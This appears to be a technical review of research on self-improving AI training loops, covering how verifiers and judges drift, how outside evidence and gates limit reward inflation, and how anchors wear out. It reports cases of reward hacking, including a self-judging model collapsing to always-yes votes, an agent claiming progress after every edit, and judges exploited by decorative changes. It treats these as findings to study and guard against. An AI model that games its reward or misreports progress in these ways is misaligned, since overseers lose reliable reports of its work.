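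The last safeguard is a penalty that lowers the probability of every yes vote given to a response that fails at least one checklist item. The system already has these votes from computing the reward, so the penalty needs no further judging.

A response might have three checklist items that receive 8, 7 and 3 yes votes out of 8. The first two items pass and become positive training examples, while the third fails and becomes a negative one. The response earns partial credit, but because it failed as a whole, the penalty discourages all 18 yes votes, including any correct ones for the first two items. This may be why a strong penalty works less well than a weak one.

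The full objective is

J(θ) = J_gen(θ) + λ_v J_ver(θ) − λ_p J_part(θ).

J_gen is the generator's reward from the checklist, J_ver is the verifier's reward for agreeing with the labelled examples, and J_part is the rate of yes votes on failed responses. The weights λ_v and λ_p set how strongly the two corrections count.

Dash and colleagues added the safeguards in stages, training for 100 steps at each stage. With the fixed labelled examples, three votes per item and λ_p = 0.5, IFEval reached 74.8 per cent. Lowering λ_p to 0.1 raised the score to 75.6. Adding the model's own recent responses raised it to 76.3, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0. Runs with separate verifiers scored much higher, but they also trained for longer.

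| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.89 |
| The model itself, unstabilised | 400 | 55.1 |
| The model itself, stabilised | 100 | 77.02 |
| Separate model, 20 billion parameters | 500 | 84.20 |
| Separate model, 120 billion parameters | 500 | 85.00 |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.92 |

The stabilised run lasted only 100 steps, while the unstabilised run went on for 400. With further training, the stabilised model might have gained more, so the 8-point gap to the largest verifier may overstate how much sharing weights hurts performance. The model might also have collapsed later, since the safeguard may only delay the decline seen in the unstabilised run. The separate verifiers were also larger models, so part of their advantage comes from better judgment rather than independence.

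When tested on individual requirements, the 120-billion-parameter model recognised 86 per cent of those a response had met but also approved 29 per cent of those it had failed. Training a generator against it still raised IFEval by 11 points. A generator can apparently learn a lot from a fairly lenient verifier, provided that the verifier can tell responses apart well enough and training can't make it more lenient.

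### One adapter for writing and judging code

Sharing weights can cause trouble even when the model has no influence over its own reward. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct using unit tests to supply the reward. They froze the original weights and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights that held just under 1 per cent of the model's parameters.

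One run trained the adapter only to write Python programs that pass the tests. The other run also reused the programs from each round as exercises. In some, the model had to pick the better of two programs, and in others, it had to repair a failing program after seeing the error message. All three tasks updated the same adapter. The two runs looked like this after five iterations:

| | Writing only | Writing, judging and repair |
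|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Pass rate on training problems (%) | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| HumanEval, solved on one attempt (%) | 79.6 | 77.1 |
| Average length of training programs (tokens) | about 180 | 95 |

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that neither run trained on, and the original model also solved 79.6 per cent of them. The combined run moved about 34 times as far from the original model, by KL divergence, without getting better at new problems. In one further iteration, its pass rate on the training problems rose to a high of 69.6 per cent while its HumanEval score stayed below the original model's, at 77.4 per cent, so a team watching only the training results would have seen progress.

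Batjargal and Tomuro call this single-adapter drift. Here drift means the whole model moving away from its original behaviour, not a loss of validity. They suggest that the tasks pull the adapter in different directions because one requires a single letter and another a full program. The combined run drifted much further than the other run, despite its stronger KL penalty.

The experiment provides little evidence about judging in particular. The exercises in picking the better program had only a twentieth of the weight of the repair exercises, and Batjargal and Tomuro left out a third type, in which the model marks a single program as correct or incorrect. Even repair didn't improve, with the original model fixing 4 of 34 failing programs and the trained one fixing 3 of 36. The combined run also made more updates than the other run, so extra training may explain some of the changes. Each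 run used a single random seed, and the gap on HumanEval is about four problems. The changes in KL divergence and program length are much larger and more regular.

Batjargal and Tomuro suggest, but have not tested, giving each role its own adapter on a shared base model. EvoRubrics already separates its generator and rubric writer this way. For a model that judges itself, separate adapters would stop the generator's training from directly changing the verifier, removing the gradient coupling that leads to always-yes collapse. The two roles would still have correlated priors, because both start from the same base model and share its blind spots.

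## Evidence from outside the loop

Freezing a copy of the verifier, or giving each role its own adapter, limits how far the verifier's standards can drift but adds no information about which answers are right. To correct a mistake that the generator and the verifier share, the loop needs evidence that neither produced. A proof checker, a bug report and a second language model can all supply such evidence, but the loop can influence some of these sources much more than others.

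### Which sources the loop can influence

Chen and colleagues rank the signals in self-improving systems by reliability. Proof checkers and other formal verifiers come first, followed by executed tests, learned judges, and the model's own confidence. Systems with more reliable signals have improved more, though Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The table below adds reference solutions and human labels, and puts the sources that the loop can influence least at the top.

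| Source | What the loop can influence | What the source misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Which statement gets a proof | A formal statement that differs from what people meant |
| Executed tests | The code, and the tests too if the loop can edit them | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Reference solutions | Which attempts the verifier compares with them | Good answers that look nothing like the reference |
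| Human labels | Which outputs people see, and how convincing they look | Faults that people overlook |
| Other models | Almost everything the other model reads | Faults invisible in the text, and shared blind spots |
| The model's own confidence | All of it, through training | Mistakes the model is sure of |

This order ranks evidence by independence, which is different from accuracy. The loop can't alter a reference solution, but an error in the solution distorts every update. The order also depends on how a team collects its evidence. Labels that people gave before the loop started are as fixed as a reference solution, while labels on outputs the verifier accepted are one-sided, like any outcome that exists only for accepted outputs.

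In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs in a small language for transforming strings, and an interpreter checked each program exactly. For each task, the model saw two examples of what the program should do and wrote eight candidates. At least one candidate reproduced both examples on 59 per cent of tasks, but at least one also got the hidden examples right on only 47 per cent. So on about one task in eight, every program that passed the visible tests was wrong.

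Strozzi then trained the model only on those of its programs that were also right on the hidden examples. The trained model solved more tasks than the original when each had 8 attempts, but with 64 attempts the original solved more in all four training runs. Training had made solutions the model could already find more likely, without enabling it to find new ones. Even a checker that rejects every wrong answer can't supply a right one that the generator never writes. Four runs of one small model can't establish this as a general limit, and Strozzi acknowledges that another group, using much longer reinforcement learning, produced a model that solved problems the model it started from had failed at any number of attempts.

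Judge models are easier to influence. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which GPT-5.5 looks at a running video game and scores it. When they replaced the game's plain coloured rectangles with free artwork, without changing the code, the art score rose to 1.8 times its previous value. Artwork chosen at random raised the score as much as artwork chosen to fit the game. The judge's scores for a fixed image hardly varied, so a consistency test would not have exposed the weakness.

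### Self-critique with nothing to check against

At the bottom of the table is the case where a model's only feedback is its own judgement. In *The Mirror Loop* (2025), models from three providers criticised and rewrote their own answers for ten rounds, on four kinds of task. According to Chen and colleagues, informational change between successive versions fell by 55 per cent over the ten rounds. A single verification step in the third round got the answers changing again.

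The amount an answer changes is a poor measure of its quality, because a good answer should stop changing at some point and an answer can change a great deal while getting worse. The figures show that unaided self-critique tends to converge, but not whether the result is correct. *The Mirror Loop* goes further and concludes that a model can't learn from recursion alone. The judge built by Jwa and colleagues is a partial counterexample. Without any labels, it corrected some of its consistent mistakes on one benchmark, although it got slightly worse on another.

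### An agent that always reports progress

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared three evaluators on the same task. An agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator counted signups among a fixed group of artificial visitors, using features such as page size and the number of form steps. The agent ran on a separate network and could not reach the simulator.

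Three versions of the loop used different evaluators to decide whether to keep each edit. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second used a stronger model that read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt warned that decorative edits can hurt. The third kept an edit only if the simulated signups had risen. Each version ran three times, with six edits per run, starting from about 33 signups.

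| Evaluator | Helpful edits accepted (%) | Other edits accepted (%) | Accepted edits that didn't help (%) | Best signups reached | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100 | 100 | 56 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Separate judge | 63 | 40 | 44 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Signup count | 100 | 0 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement after all 54 edits, so its reports could not distinguish helpful edits from unhelpful ones. The judge was more selective, but it approved a neat new header that lost 23 signups and rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16. The zero in the last row is true by definition, because that evaluator used the same count that Park and Choi used to define a helpful edit.

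A control task gives better evidence about the cause. The page had to meet five written requirements, such as having exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text, and the judge could check all five by reading it. On this task the same judge accepted no useless edits, while half of the edits accepted on the agent's own report were useless. The judge had enough skill for both tasks, but on the signup task what it read did not include the deciding information. A stronger judge reading the same material would probably not have solved the problem.

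The outside evidence could also be very sparse. When the signup count decided which edits to keep but the agent was told only whether each edit was accepted or rejected, the final count averaged 110.0 instead of 113.0.

This was a small pilot in a simulated world, and Park and Choi changed the definition of a failed edit after registering their plan. The original definition counted only edits with exactly zero effect, which excluded every harmful edit, so none of the evaluators failed under it. The agent could not fake the signup count, but a higher count was not always what the site's owner would have wanted. For example, the count rewarded the agent for removing the email verification step, a change the judge had rejected on the reasonable ground that it would only add unverified signups.

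### A verifier that learns from a copy with the answer

Besides showing whether an answer is right, a reference solution can help a model find the error in a wrong one, because comparing two solutions is easier than solving the problem. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) starts from the observation that a model often misses the flaw in a plausible solution but can locate it when it also sees a correct one.

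Their verifier works in a loop with a generator. It reads an attempted solution, accepts or rejects it, and explains what is wrong. The generator revises its attempt, and the exchange continues until the verifier accepts or a limit of 20 rounds runs out. To train the verifier, they use one model in two roles:

1. The generator attempts a problem x and produces a solution y.
2. The teacher, V*, sees x, y and the reference solution s, and can give a verdict and feedback based on the comparison.
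3. The student, V_θ, sees only x and y, and writes its own verdict and feedback.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The objective to minimise is

L(θ) = E[D(V_θ(·|x, y), V*(·|x, y, s))] + λ L_RL(θ).

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when student and teacher give every possible response the same probability. L_RL rewards the student for correctly judging whether y is correct, and λ sets the weight of that reward. After training, the student runs without reference solutions.

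Wu and Raghunathan tested this on science problems that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had either never solved in 32 attempts ("hardest") or solved less than a fifth of the time ("hard").

| System | Hardest (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with self-trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0 | 23.6 |

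The gains in mathematics were smaller. On the hardest problems, the trained verifier raised accuracy to 5.5 per cent, about twice the best result with an untrained one.

An untrained verifier gave the generator's revisions higher scores from round to round while accuracy stagnated. This reward inflation occurred within a single exchange, without any change to the weights. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of those accepted by the trained verifier were correct.

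Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly, even though it also used the true answers. A verdict label shows that a solution is wrong but not where. To separate the effect of explanations from that of verdicts, Wu and Raghunathan gave the generator perfect verdicts and varied only the explanation. On the hard mathematics problems, the untrained verifier's explanations added 5.2 points compared with only telling the generator that its solution seemed incorrect, and the trained verifier's added another 3.2. However, a student that trained on explanations written by the teacher made no progress, which Wu and Raghunathan attribute to its never having practised on its own text.

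They then trained the generator with the new verifier in the loop. The verifier supplied explanations, but the reward came from checking the final answer against the answer key, so the verifier's approval could not raise the generator's reward. Accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on hard problems, after ordinary training had stopped producing gains. When the same generator trained this way with its own feedback, without the trained verifier or any reference solutions, its accuracy after 20 rounds of feedback was 39.4 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent with the trained verifier. The answer key, which both versions used, may therefore matter more here than the quality of the explanations.

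Wu and Raghunathan ran only one round and kept the verifier frozen while the generator trained. They suggest alternating verifier and generator training but have not tried it, so their results are not evidence about long-run stability. The generator's mistakes change as it learns, and a second round would have to train the verifier on the new ones. Reference solutions would give that training a source of information from outside the loop, but only on problems that have them.

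### When to ask people

For many tasks no reference exists, and people have to supply the evidence. Because their time is expensive, a team needs a rule for when to ask them. *Verifine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA, VeriFine, that has such a rule. The system trains a model that drives a car or steers a robot and explains its decisions. Claude Opus 5 scores the explanations against a rubric with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the action is safe and whether the reasons match what the cameras show. A much smaller model learns to imitate these scores and supplies the training reward.

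The rule compares this changing judge with a fixed one. The fixed judge scores the driving model on 2,134 situations that experts have checked, by comparing its explanations with reference explanations. With ΔP for the latest change in the fixed judge's score and ΔR for the change in the current judge's score, the system tracks two quantities:

stagnation: the average of the last K values of ΔP

disagreement: G = |ΔR − ΔP|

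A small average means the driving model has stopped improving. A large G means the rewards and the anchored measure have diverged. Either can be a reason to ask for human help. The system checks every 150 training steps, with K = 4 and a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the last four changes in the fixed score were 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Their average is 0.4, which is below the threshold if the threshold is in points on the 100-point scale. If the current judge's score rose by 3 points at the last check, G is 2.8, and training is probably exploiting the judge.

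People then score a selection of the newest outputs, focusing on uncertain and disputed cases. An agent revises the rubric and keeps only the revisions that improve agreement with the human scores. On ordinary driving scenes, the first judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). On difficult scenes produced by the improved driving model, the correlation fell to 0.07. The recalibrated judge reached 0.74 on the same scenes. The system had picked those scenes partly because the judge and people disagreed on them, so the drop overstates how badly the first judge did in general.

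Training results suggest that the recalibrated judges also worked better as training rewards. In one comparison, Zhou, Luo and colleagues trained the same driving model on randomly chosen data, using each version of the judge as the reward, and measured the results with the fixed judge.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Score with random data | Score with data chosen by the judge |
|---|---|---|
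| None (before training) | 60.6 | – |
| Version 1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Version 2 | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Version 3 | 68.5 | 71.6 |

With random data, training on the first judge's rewards made the model slightly worse. Training on rewards from versions 2 and 3 of the judge produced clear gains with the same amount of data.

The fixed judge can inherit faults from its training. It learned from scores that Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave using a rubric with the same main parts, so a fault in the rubric could affect both judges without producing a gap between them. People could also revise their earlier scores during calibration, but for the final test a separate group scored the cases without seeing the judge's scores, and those labels stayed fixed. Zhou, Luo and colleagues mention the further limitation that the 2,134 situations do not change as the driving model meets new kinds of trouble. The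 experiment ran for three rounds and restarted the driving model from the same checkpoint each time, so it did not follow one model through a long series of updates.

### How accurate a verifier has to be

Even with outside evidence, a verifier will make mistakes. Two rates describe them. The true-accept rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The difference between them is the Youden index:

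J = true-accept rate − false-accept rate.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. In the website experiment, the agent's own report had a J of 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, and the separate judge had a J of 0.63 − 0.40 = 0.23.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models reinforcement learning in which such a verifier supplies the reward, and examines whether the verifier's errors only slow learning or can also reverse it. In the model, the outcome depends only on J. If J is above 0, wrong reasoning dies out, and errors mainly affect how long that takes. If J is exactly 0, training has no tendency either way. If J is below 0, wrong reasoning grows until it dominates. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial verifier errors reproduced the boundary at 0.

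A simplified calculation shows where the boundary comes from. Let a be the true-accept rate, b the false-accept rate, and p the share of the generator's answers that are wrong. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, so the average reward is (1 − p)a + pb, which equals a − pJ. A wrong answer earns b on average. Its expected advantage is therefore

b − (a − pJ) = −(1 − p)J.

Since 1 − p can't be negative, the sign depends only on J. Suppose half of the answers are wrong.

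| | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accepts wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| J | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Average advantage of a right answer | +0.30 | −0.025 |
| Average advantage of a wrong answer | −0.30 | +0.025 |

Verifier 1 accepts nearly a third of wrong answers, but training against it still favours right ones. Verifier 2 accepts right answers just as often as Verifier 1, yet training against it makes the generator worse. In this simplified model, the odds of a wrong answer change at a rate proportional to J, so training against Verifier 2 worsens the generator only a twelfth as fast as training against Verifier 1 improves it, and a short trial might miss the decline.

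Accuracy alone can hide the difference. If 95 per cent of the answers in a test are right, Verifier 2 gives the correct verdict on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 86 per cent of them, so a team that reports only accuracy would think the verifier is fairly good. To estimate J, the team needs enough wrong answers in the test to measure the false-accept rate separately.

The calculation also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Suppose Verifier 1 always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up an eighth of the mistakes, and accepts the others 20 per cent of the time. The average is still 0.30 and J is still 0.60. But Verifier 1 accepts that kind more often than it accepts right answers (1.00 against 0.90), so that kind spreads as the other mistakes disappear, and J falls towards −0.10. A positive J at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee that J will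 stay positive, and a self-updating verifier needs fresh measurements on the mistakes the generator currently makes.

Other experiments support this distinction between scattered and systematic errors. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues cite work by Plesner and colleagues in which random errors in up to 15 per cent of the rewards lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. They also cite work by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic verifier errors could make training collapse.

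### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues directly tested how a verifier's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right, affects a loop in which a model trains on its own accepted outputs. Their generator, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote complete video games for the Godot game engine from short descriptions. A strict check ran each game briefly and accepted it only if no errors appeared. A lenient check accepted any game whose project the engine could open before quitting.

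Of 888 games, the lenient check accepted 887 and the strict check accepted 73. If the strict check counts as the truth, the lenient one has a J of about 0.001. The researchers trained one model on 67 games that had passed the strict check and another on 67 that had passed the lenient check, 54 of which were broken. The training was otherwise identical, and included the same 111 human-supplied examples. On types of game that neither model had trained on, 8.8 per cent of the starting model's games ran cleanly, compared with 13.6 per cent for the model trained with the strict check and 8.6 per cent for the one trained with the lenient check. After three rounds of training with the strict check, the figure was 42.2 per cent.

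The strict check both selected the training data and measured the result, which could exaggerate the benefit. But a judge that had no part in the training also found improvement. The number of games that ran and matched their description rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100.

A second experiment varied precision in steps. It always trained the model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems, a known share of which passed every hidden test.

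| Correct solutions in the training set (%) | Gain on new problems (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.39 |
| 87.5 | 6.32 |
| 75 | 5.37 |
| 50 | 3.59 |
| 25 | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision, which depends on both the verifier and the difficulty of the problems. When half of the answers are right, Verifier 1 from the example above accepts 45 right and 15 wrong answers out of every 100, a precision of 75 per cent. When only a tenth are right, it accepts 9 right and 27 wrong, so its precision falls to 25 per cent and, by the figures in the table, it would produce about a third of the gain. A moderately good verifier is therefore least useful as a filter on the problems where the generator most needs to improve.

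In this kind of training, rejecting correct solutions did almost no harm. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem changed the result by 0.03 points, while replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong solutions lowered it by 1.58 points. But the experiment kept the same number of training examples for each problem. A verifier that rejected every correct solution to one type of problem would remove that type from the training data, and the loop could entrench the error.

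Wrong rejections matter more when the verifier supplies a reward. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, using one verifier that rejected a quarter of the right answers and another that accepted a quarter of the wrong ones. Both had a J of about 0.75. When the first verifier wrongly rejected an answer, training pushed the model away from it. The model's answers during training with this verifier scored 0.61 by the true tests, compared with 0.70 when the verifier made no errors. On new problems, wrong rejections seemed to do 1.9 points more harm than wrong acceptances, but the difference was too uncertain to be sure. J may determine whether wrong reasoning grows or shrinks, as in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, but two verifiers with the same J do not necessarily train a model equally well.

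### How little outside evidence is enough

Several of these experiments achieved much with little outside evidence. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues cut the number of strictly checked games from 67 to 8 and still raised the share of working games from 8.8 to 11.3 per cent, about half the gain they got with all 67. In *The Mirror Loop*, one verification step in ten rounds got stalled answers changing again. Accept-or-reject decisions were enough for the website agent.

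These small numbers can understate how much outside evidence was needed, though. In VeriFine, people scored 612 driving cases to calibrate the judge, far fewer than the 25,000 examples in each training run. But deciding when to ask them took another 2,134 expert-checked situations and a fixed judge trained on about 500,000 pairs of explanations. Likewise, the 8 games were added to 111 examples that people had supplied, and the engine had to run hundreds of candidates to find clean ones.

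Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that nobody has established how much outside evidence a loop needs to prevent this. They cite Zenil's argument that a loop degenerates if the outside share of its signal shrinks towards zero. The share provided by a fixed set of human labels shrinks as the loop adds its own verdicts to the training data. If the loop adds 10,000 verdicts per round, 600 human labels make up 5.7 per cent of the data after one round and 0.6 per cent after ten. The team can give the labels more weight, but this doesn't make them more informative about kinds of output that the generator started producing after the labelling.

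## Testing new rules before adopting them

Good outside evidence can still lead to a bad update. For example, if one careless developer caused all of last week's bugs, a script that rewrites a code reviewer's checklist might add a rule that rejects sound code from everyone else. A gate is a procedure for deciding whether a proposed update takes effect. A common kind runs the old and new versions of the verifier on an anchor, a set of examples with fixed labels, and adopts the new one only if it scores higher.

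The idea of checking a change before adopting it goes back to the Gödel machine, a program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for language models, whose performance can be measured only with noisy tests, so newer systems rely on test results instead.

### Freezing the evaluator between checkpoints

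In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a gate for verifiers that evolve alongside the agents they judge. Their system searches through a growing archive of workspaces. Each workspace contains the code and prompts of a task agent (such as a paper writer), an evaluator that judges its work (such as a paper reviewer), and a meta-agent that writes edited copies of the whole workspace. Workspaces whose descendants do well get more chances to produce copies.

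1. The system freezes one evaluator for an epoch, the stretch of the search between two checkpoints. This evaluator judges every task agent, so all its scores within an epoch rest on the same criteria.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agent writes new evaluators, the challengers. The system scores them on an anchor. For paper reviewers, this is a set of papers with known accept or reject decisions.
3. At the checkpoint, the system installs the evaluator with the best anchor score. A tie leaves the current one in place.
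4. If the evaluator has changed, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. Scores from other sources, such as executed tests, remain. So do the agents' outputs, which the new evaluator can judge when the search returns to them.

To allow for luck, the system ranks evaluators by the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S is the number of correct verdicts and F is the number of wrong ones. This distribution describes the plausible values of an evaluator's true share of correct verdicts. An evaluator with 9 of 10 verdicts right gets 0.64, and one with 80 of 100 right gets 0.73, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw share.

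Erasure prevents the search from mixing two standards. Without it, a writer that a lenient reviewer accepted nine times out of ten would outrank one that a strict reviewer accepted five times out of ten. When Iacob and colleagues switched erasure off, the ranking of the archive hardly changed after a reviewer was replaced, so the new reviewer had little influence on the search.

Replacing erased scores takes a lot of work, so the distance between checkpoints doubles each time. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, this schedule limits the number of scores to redo to about 24,600, compared with about 750,000 for a checkpoint every 100 evaluations. But later evaluators stay in place longer, so a bad one chosen at the last checkpoint can guide up to half of the search.

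### Turning accepted outputs against a lenient evaluator

The reviewers' anchor contained only papers by people, so a good score on it did not show how a reviewer would treat machine-written text. The best reviewer from a comparison search agreed with 88 per cent of the known decisions on papers by people and accepted 45 per cent of those papers, but it accepted between 64 and 86 per cent of the papers that the evolved writers produced.

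Iacob and colleagues therefore add an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer takes over, the machine-written papers that the old one had accepted go into the pool, and later challengers earn credit for rejecting them. The score becomes

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is the share of good anchor papers the reviewer accepts, p₋ the share of bad anchor papers it rejects, and r the share of the pool it rejects. Accepting everything and rejecting everything both earn 0.5, so blanket strictness brings no advantage. However, a challenger that rejects 10 per cent more of the pool can afford to lose 5 per cent of the good papers.

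With the pool in use, the search selected a reviewer that accepted 32 per cent of human papers and about 30 per cent of machine-written ones. It agreed with 80 per cent of the known decisions, down from 84 per cent. The reviewer was too strict on human papers, since half of those in the test deserved acceptance.

Using the pool also assumes that the old reviewer should have rejected every paper in it. Nobody checked this, and if the pool contains good papers, a reviewer is penalised for recognising them. Equal acceptance rates are the right goal only if the machine-written papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody checked either.

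### Results, and agents without an anchor

The comparison system ran a similar search but kept its evaluation fixed. On the two coding benchmarks, it used only executable tests, without an evolving code reviewer.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluation | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | New tasks solved (%) | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Polyglot (programming exercises) | New tasks solved (%) | 69.9 | 71.7 |
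| Paper writing | Papers accepted by a panel (%) | 21.8 | 40.5 |
| Proof writing | Average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The DeepSWE test had only 28 tasks, so the difference is two tasks, 23 solved against 21. It's also doubtful that better verdicts caused it. Six of the seven code reviewers installed during the search accepted 82 to 100 per cent of the patches that failed the tests and accepted passing patches at about the same rate, so their Youden index was close to zero, between −0.04 and 0.08. The winning coder appeared while these lenient reviewers were in use. Most of the edits the system kept were to code that the coder and the reviewer share, so work on the reviewer may have improved the coder directly.

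The gain in paper writing is larger, and most of it does not depend on extra computation. The writer with a 40.5 per cent acceptance rate used about five times as much search as the comparison writer, but another writer reached 38.8 per cent with nearly the same computation as the comparison writer. Four model reviewers, one of them from the evolving system itself, judged the papers, and no human expert did. Without the evolving system's reviewer, acceptance still rose from 25.7 to 43.7 per cent.

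In proof writing, removing the system's own grader from the panel changes the results more. The evolved prover then scores 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the fixed-evaluation search and 4.08 for a hand-designed prover.

Paper writers and provers have no anchor of their own, because no benchmark measures whether a newly written paper or proof is good. If one writer gets 60 per cent of its papers past the second reviewer and another gets 40 per cent past the third, the scores don't show which writer is better. The system can therefore identify a best writer only within each epoch. The gate guards against bad changes to the reviewer, but the writer's quality still depends entirely on that reviewer being right.

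A smaller experiment tested what happens when the reviewer is never replaced. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's papers, but it agreed with only 78 per cent of the anchor decisions. In the runs where reviewers were replaced, they agreed with 91 to 95 per cent. One of these runs left out the pool and another left out erasure, but the margins of error overlap too much to show how much either feature contributes.

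### The most that one replacement can lose

A gate can install a worse verifier because anchor scores are estimates. Let Q(V) be the true score of version V and b(V) its estimate, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than η. The gate adopts V_new only if its estimate is at least as high as that of V_old. Then

Q(V_new) ≥ b(V_new) − η ≥ b(V_old) − η ≥ Q(V_old) − 2η.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the gate's rule. So one replacement can lower the true score by at most 2η. With η = 0.02, a verifier with a true score of 0.80 might have a measured score of 0.78, while a challenger with a true score of 0.765 has a measured score of 0.785. The gate would adopt the challenger, and the true score would fall by 0.035, just under the maximum of 0.04.

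The maximum loss over ten replacements depends on whether the team re-estimates the scores each time. If each version keeps one fixed estimate, no replacement lowers the estimate, so the last version's is at least as high as the first's. Applying the same three steps to those two versions limits the total loss to 2η, or 0.04. If the team re-estimates the scores each time, a version's estimate can be 0.02 too high when it is adopted and 0.02 too low when it is replaced. Each replacement can then lower the true score by up to 0.04, and ten can lower it by up to 0.40.

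Such a run of bad luck is unlikely, but the gate's rule makes it more likely. When the gate picks the highest of many estimates, it tends to pick a version whose estimate was too high. New estimates remove that version's advantage, and the next version that gets a high estimate by luck replaces it.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine used scores that could change. On DeepSWE, it replaced the code reviewer eleven times but used only eight different reviewers, so some must have returned after being replaced. This can't happen with fixed scores on a fixed anchor, because each new reviewer would have to score higher than the one it replaced. Either the estimates changed as more results came in, or the changing pool altered what the score measured.

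Regulators of medical software call the accumulation of small losses bio-creep. It occurred regularly in the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) under approval policies that had no guaranteed error rate. One protection is to compare every challenger with the original version as well as the current one. If each challenger must match the original's estimated score from the same round, the total loss stays within 2η, even when the team re-estimates the scores each round.

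### How many labels a small error takes

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of labels needed for a chosen η. In the form used by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, it covers k candidates and n labelled examples drawn at random from the kind of outputs the verifier will judge. The probability that any of the k estimates is off by more than η is at most

2k·exp(−2η²n).

For 95 per cent confidence, we set this to 0.05 and solve for n:

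n = log(2k/0.05) / (2η²).

With 20 candidates, the logarithm is about 6.68.

| Labels (n) | Largest error of any estimate (η) | Largest loss from one replacement (2η) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1,340 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 8,400 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 33,400 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels, while going from 20 candidates to 200 takes only a third more. The anchors used by Iacob and colleagues had about 100 items each. Their 2η bound applies to the score on those particular items, and a comparison that covers all of them leaves no error. For new papers or patches, 100 labels give only a very weak guarantee.

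The table describes the worst case, and comparing two versions directly often requires fewer labels. If both give the same accept-or-reject verdict on an output, both are right or both are wrong, so its label doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. A team that runs two versions on 400 outputs and finds 40 disagreements needs to label only those 40.

### Why an anchor wears out

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the candidates were produced without using the anchor, which is true only in the first round. From the second round on, the update rule builds on a version that was selected partly because it happened to fit the anchor's labels. After many rounds, the verifier may fit the anchor much better than it fits new outputs.

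Blum and Hardt show that someone can get a high score by submitting random verdicts many times, keeping the submissions that score above one half, and combining them by majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 400 labels and 200 random submissions, the combined verdicts would score about 65 per cent on the anchor but would be right only half the time on new outputs. A script that tries 200 rewordings of a checklist and merges those that raised the anchor score does something similar, even if nobody intends to cheat.

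A team can replace the labels regularly, but this is expensive, and estimating every score again allows losses to add up as described above. It can instead reveal less about the anchor. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, a set of test labels that an analyst can reach only through a program. The analyst works with a separate training set. For each question, the program compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it tells the analyst only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a value with random noise added. The number of questions the holdout can answer grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of its size.

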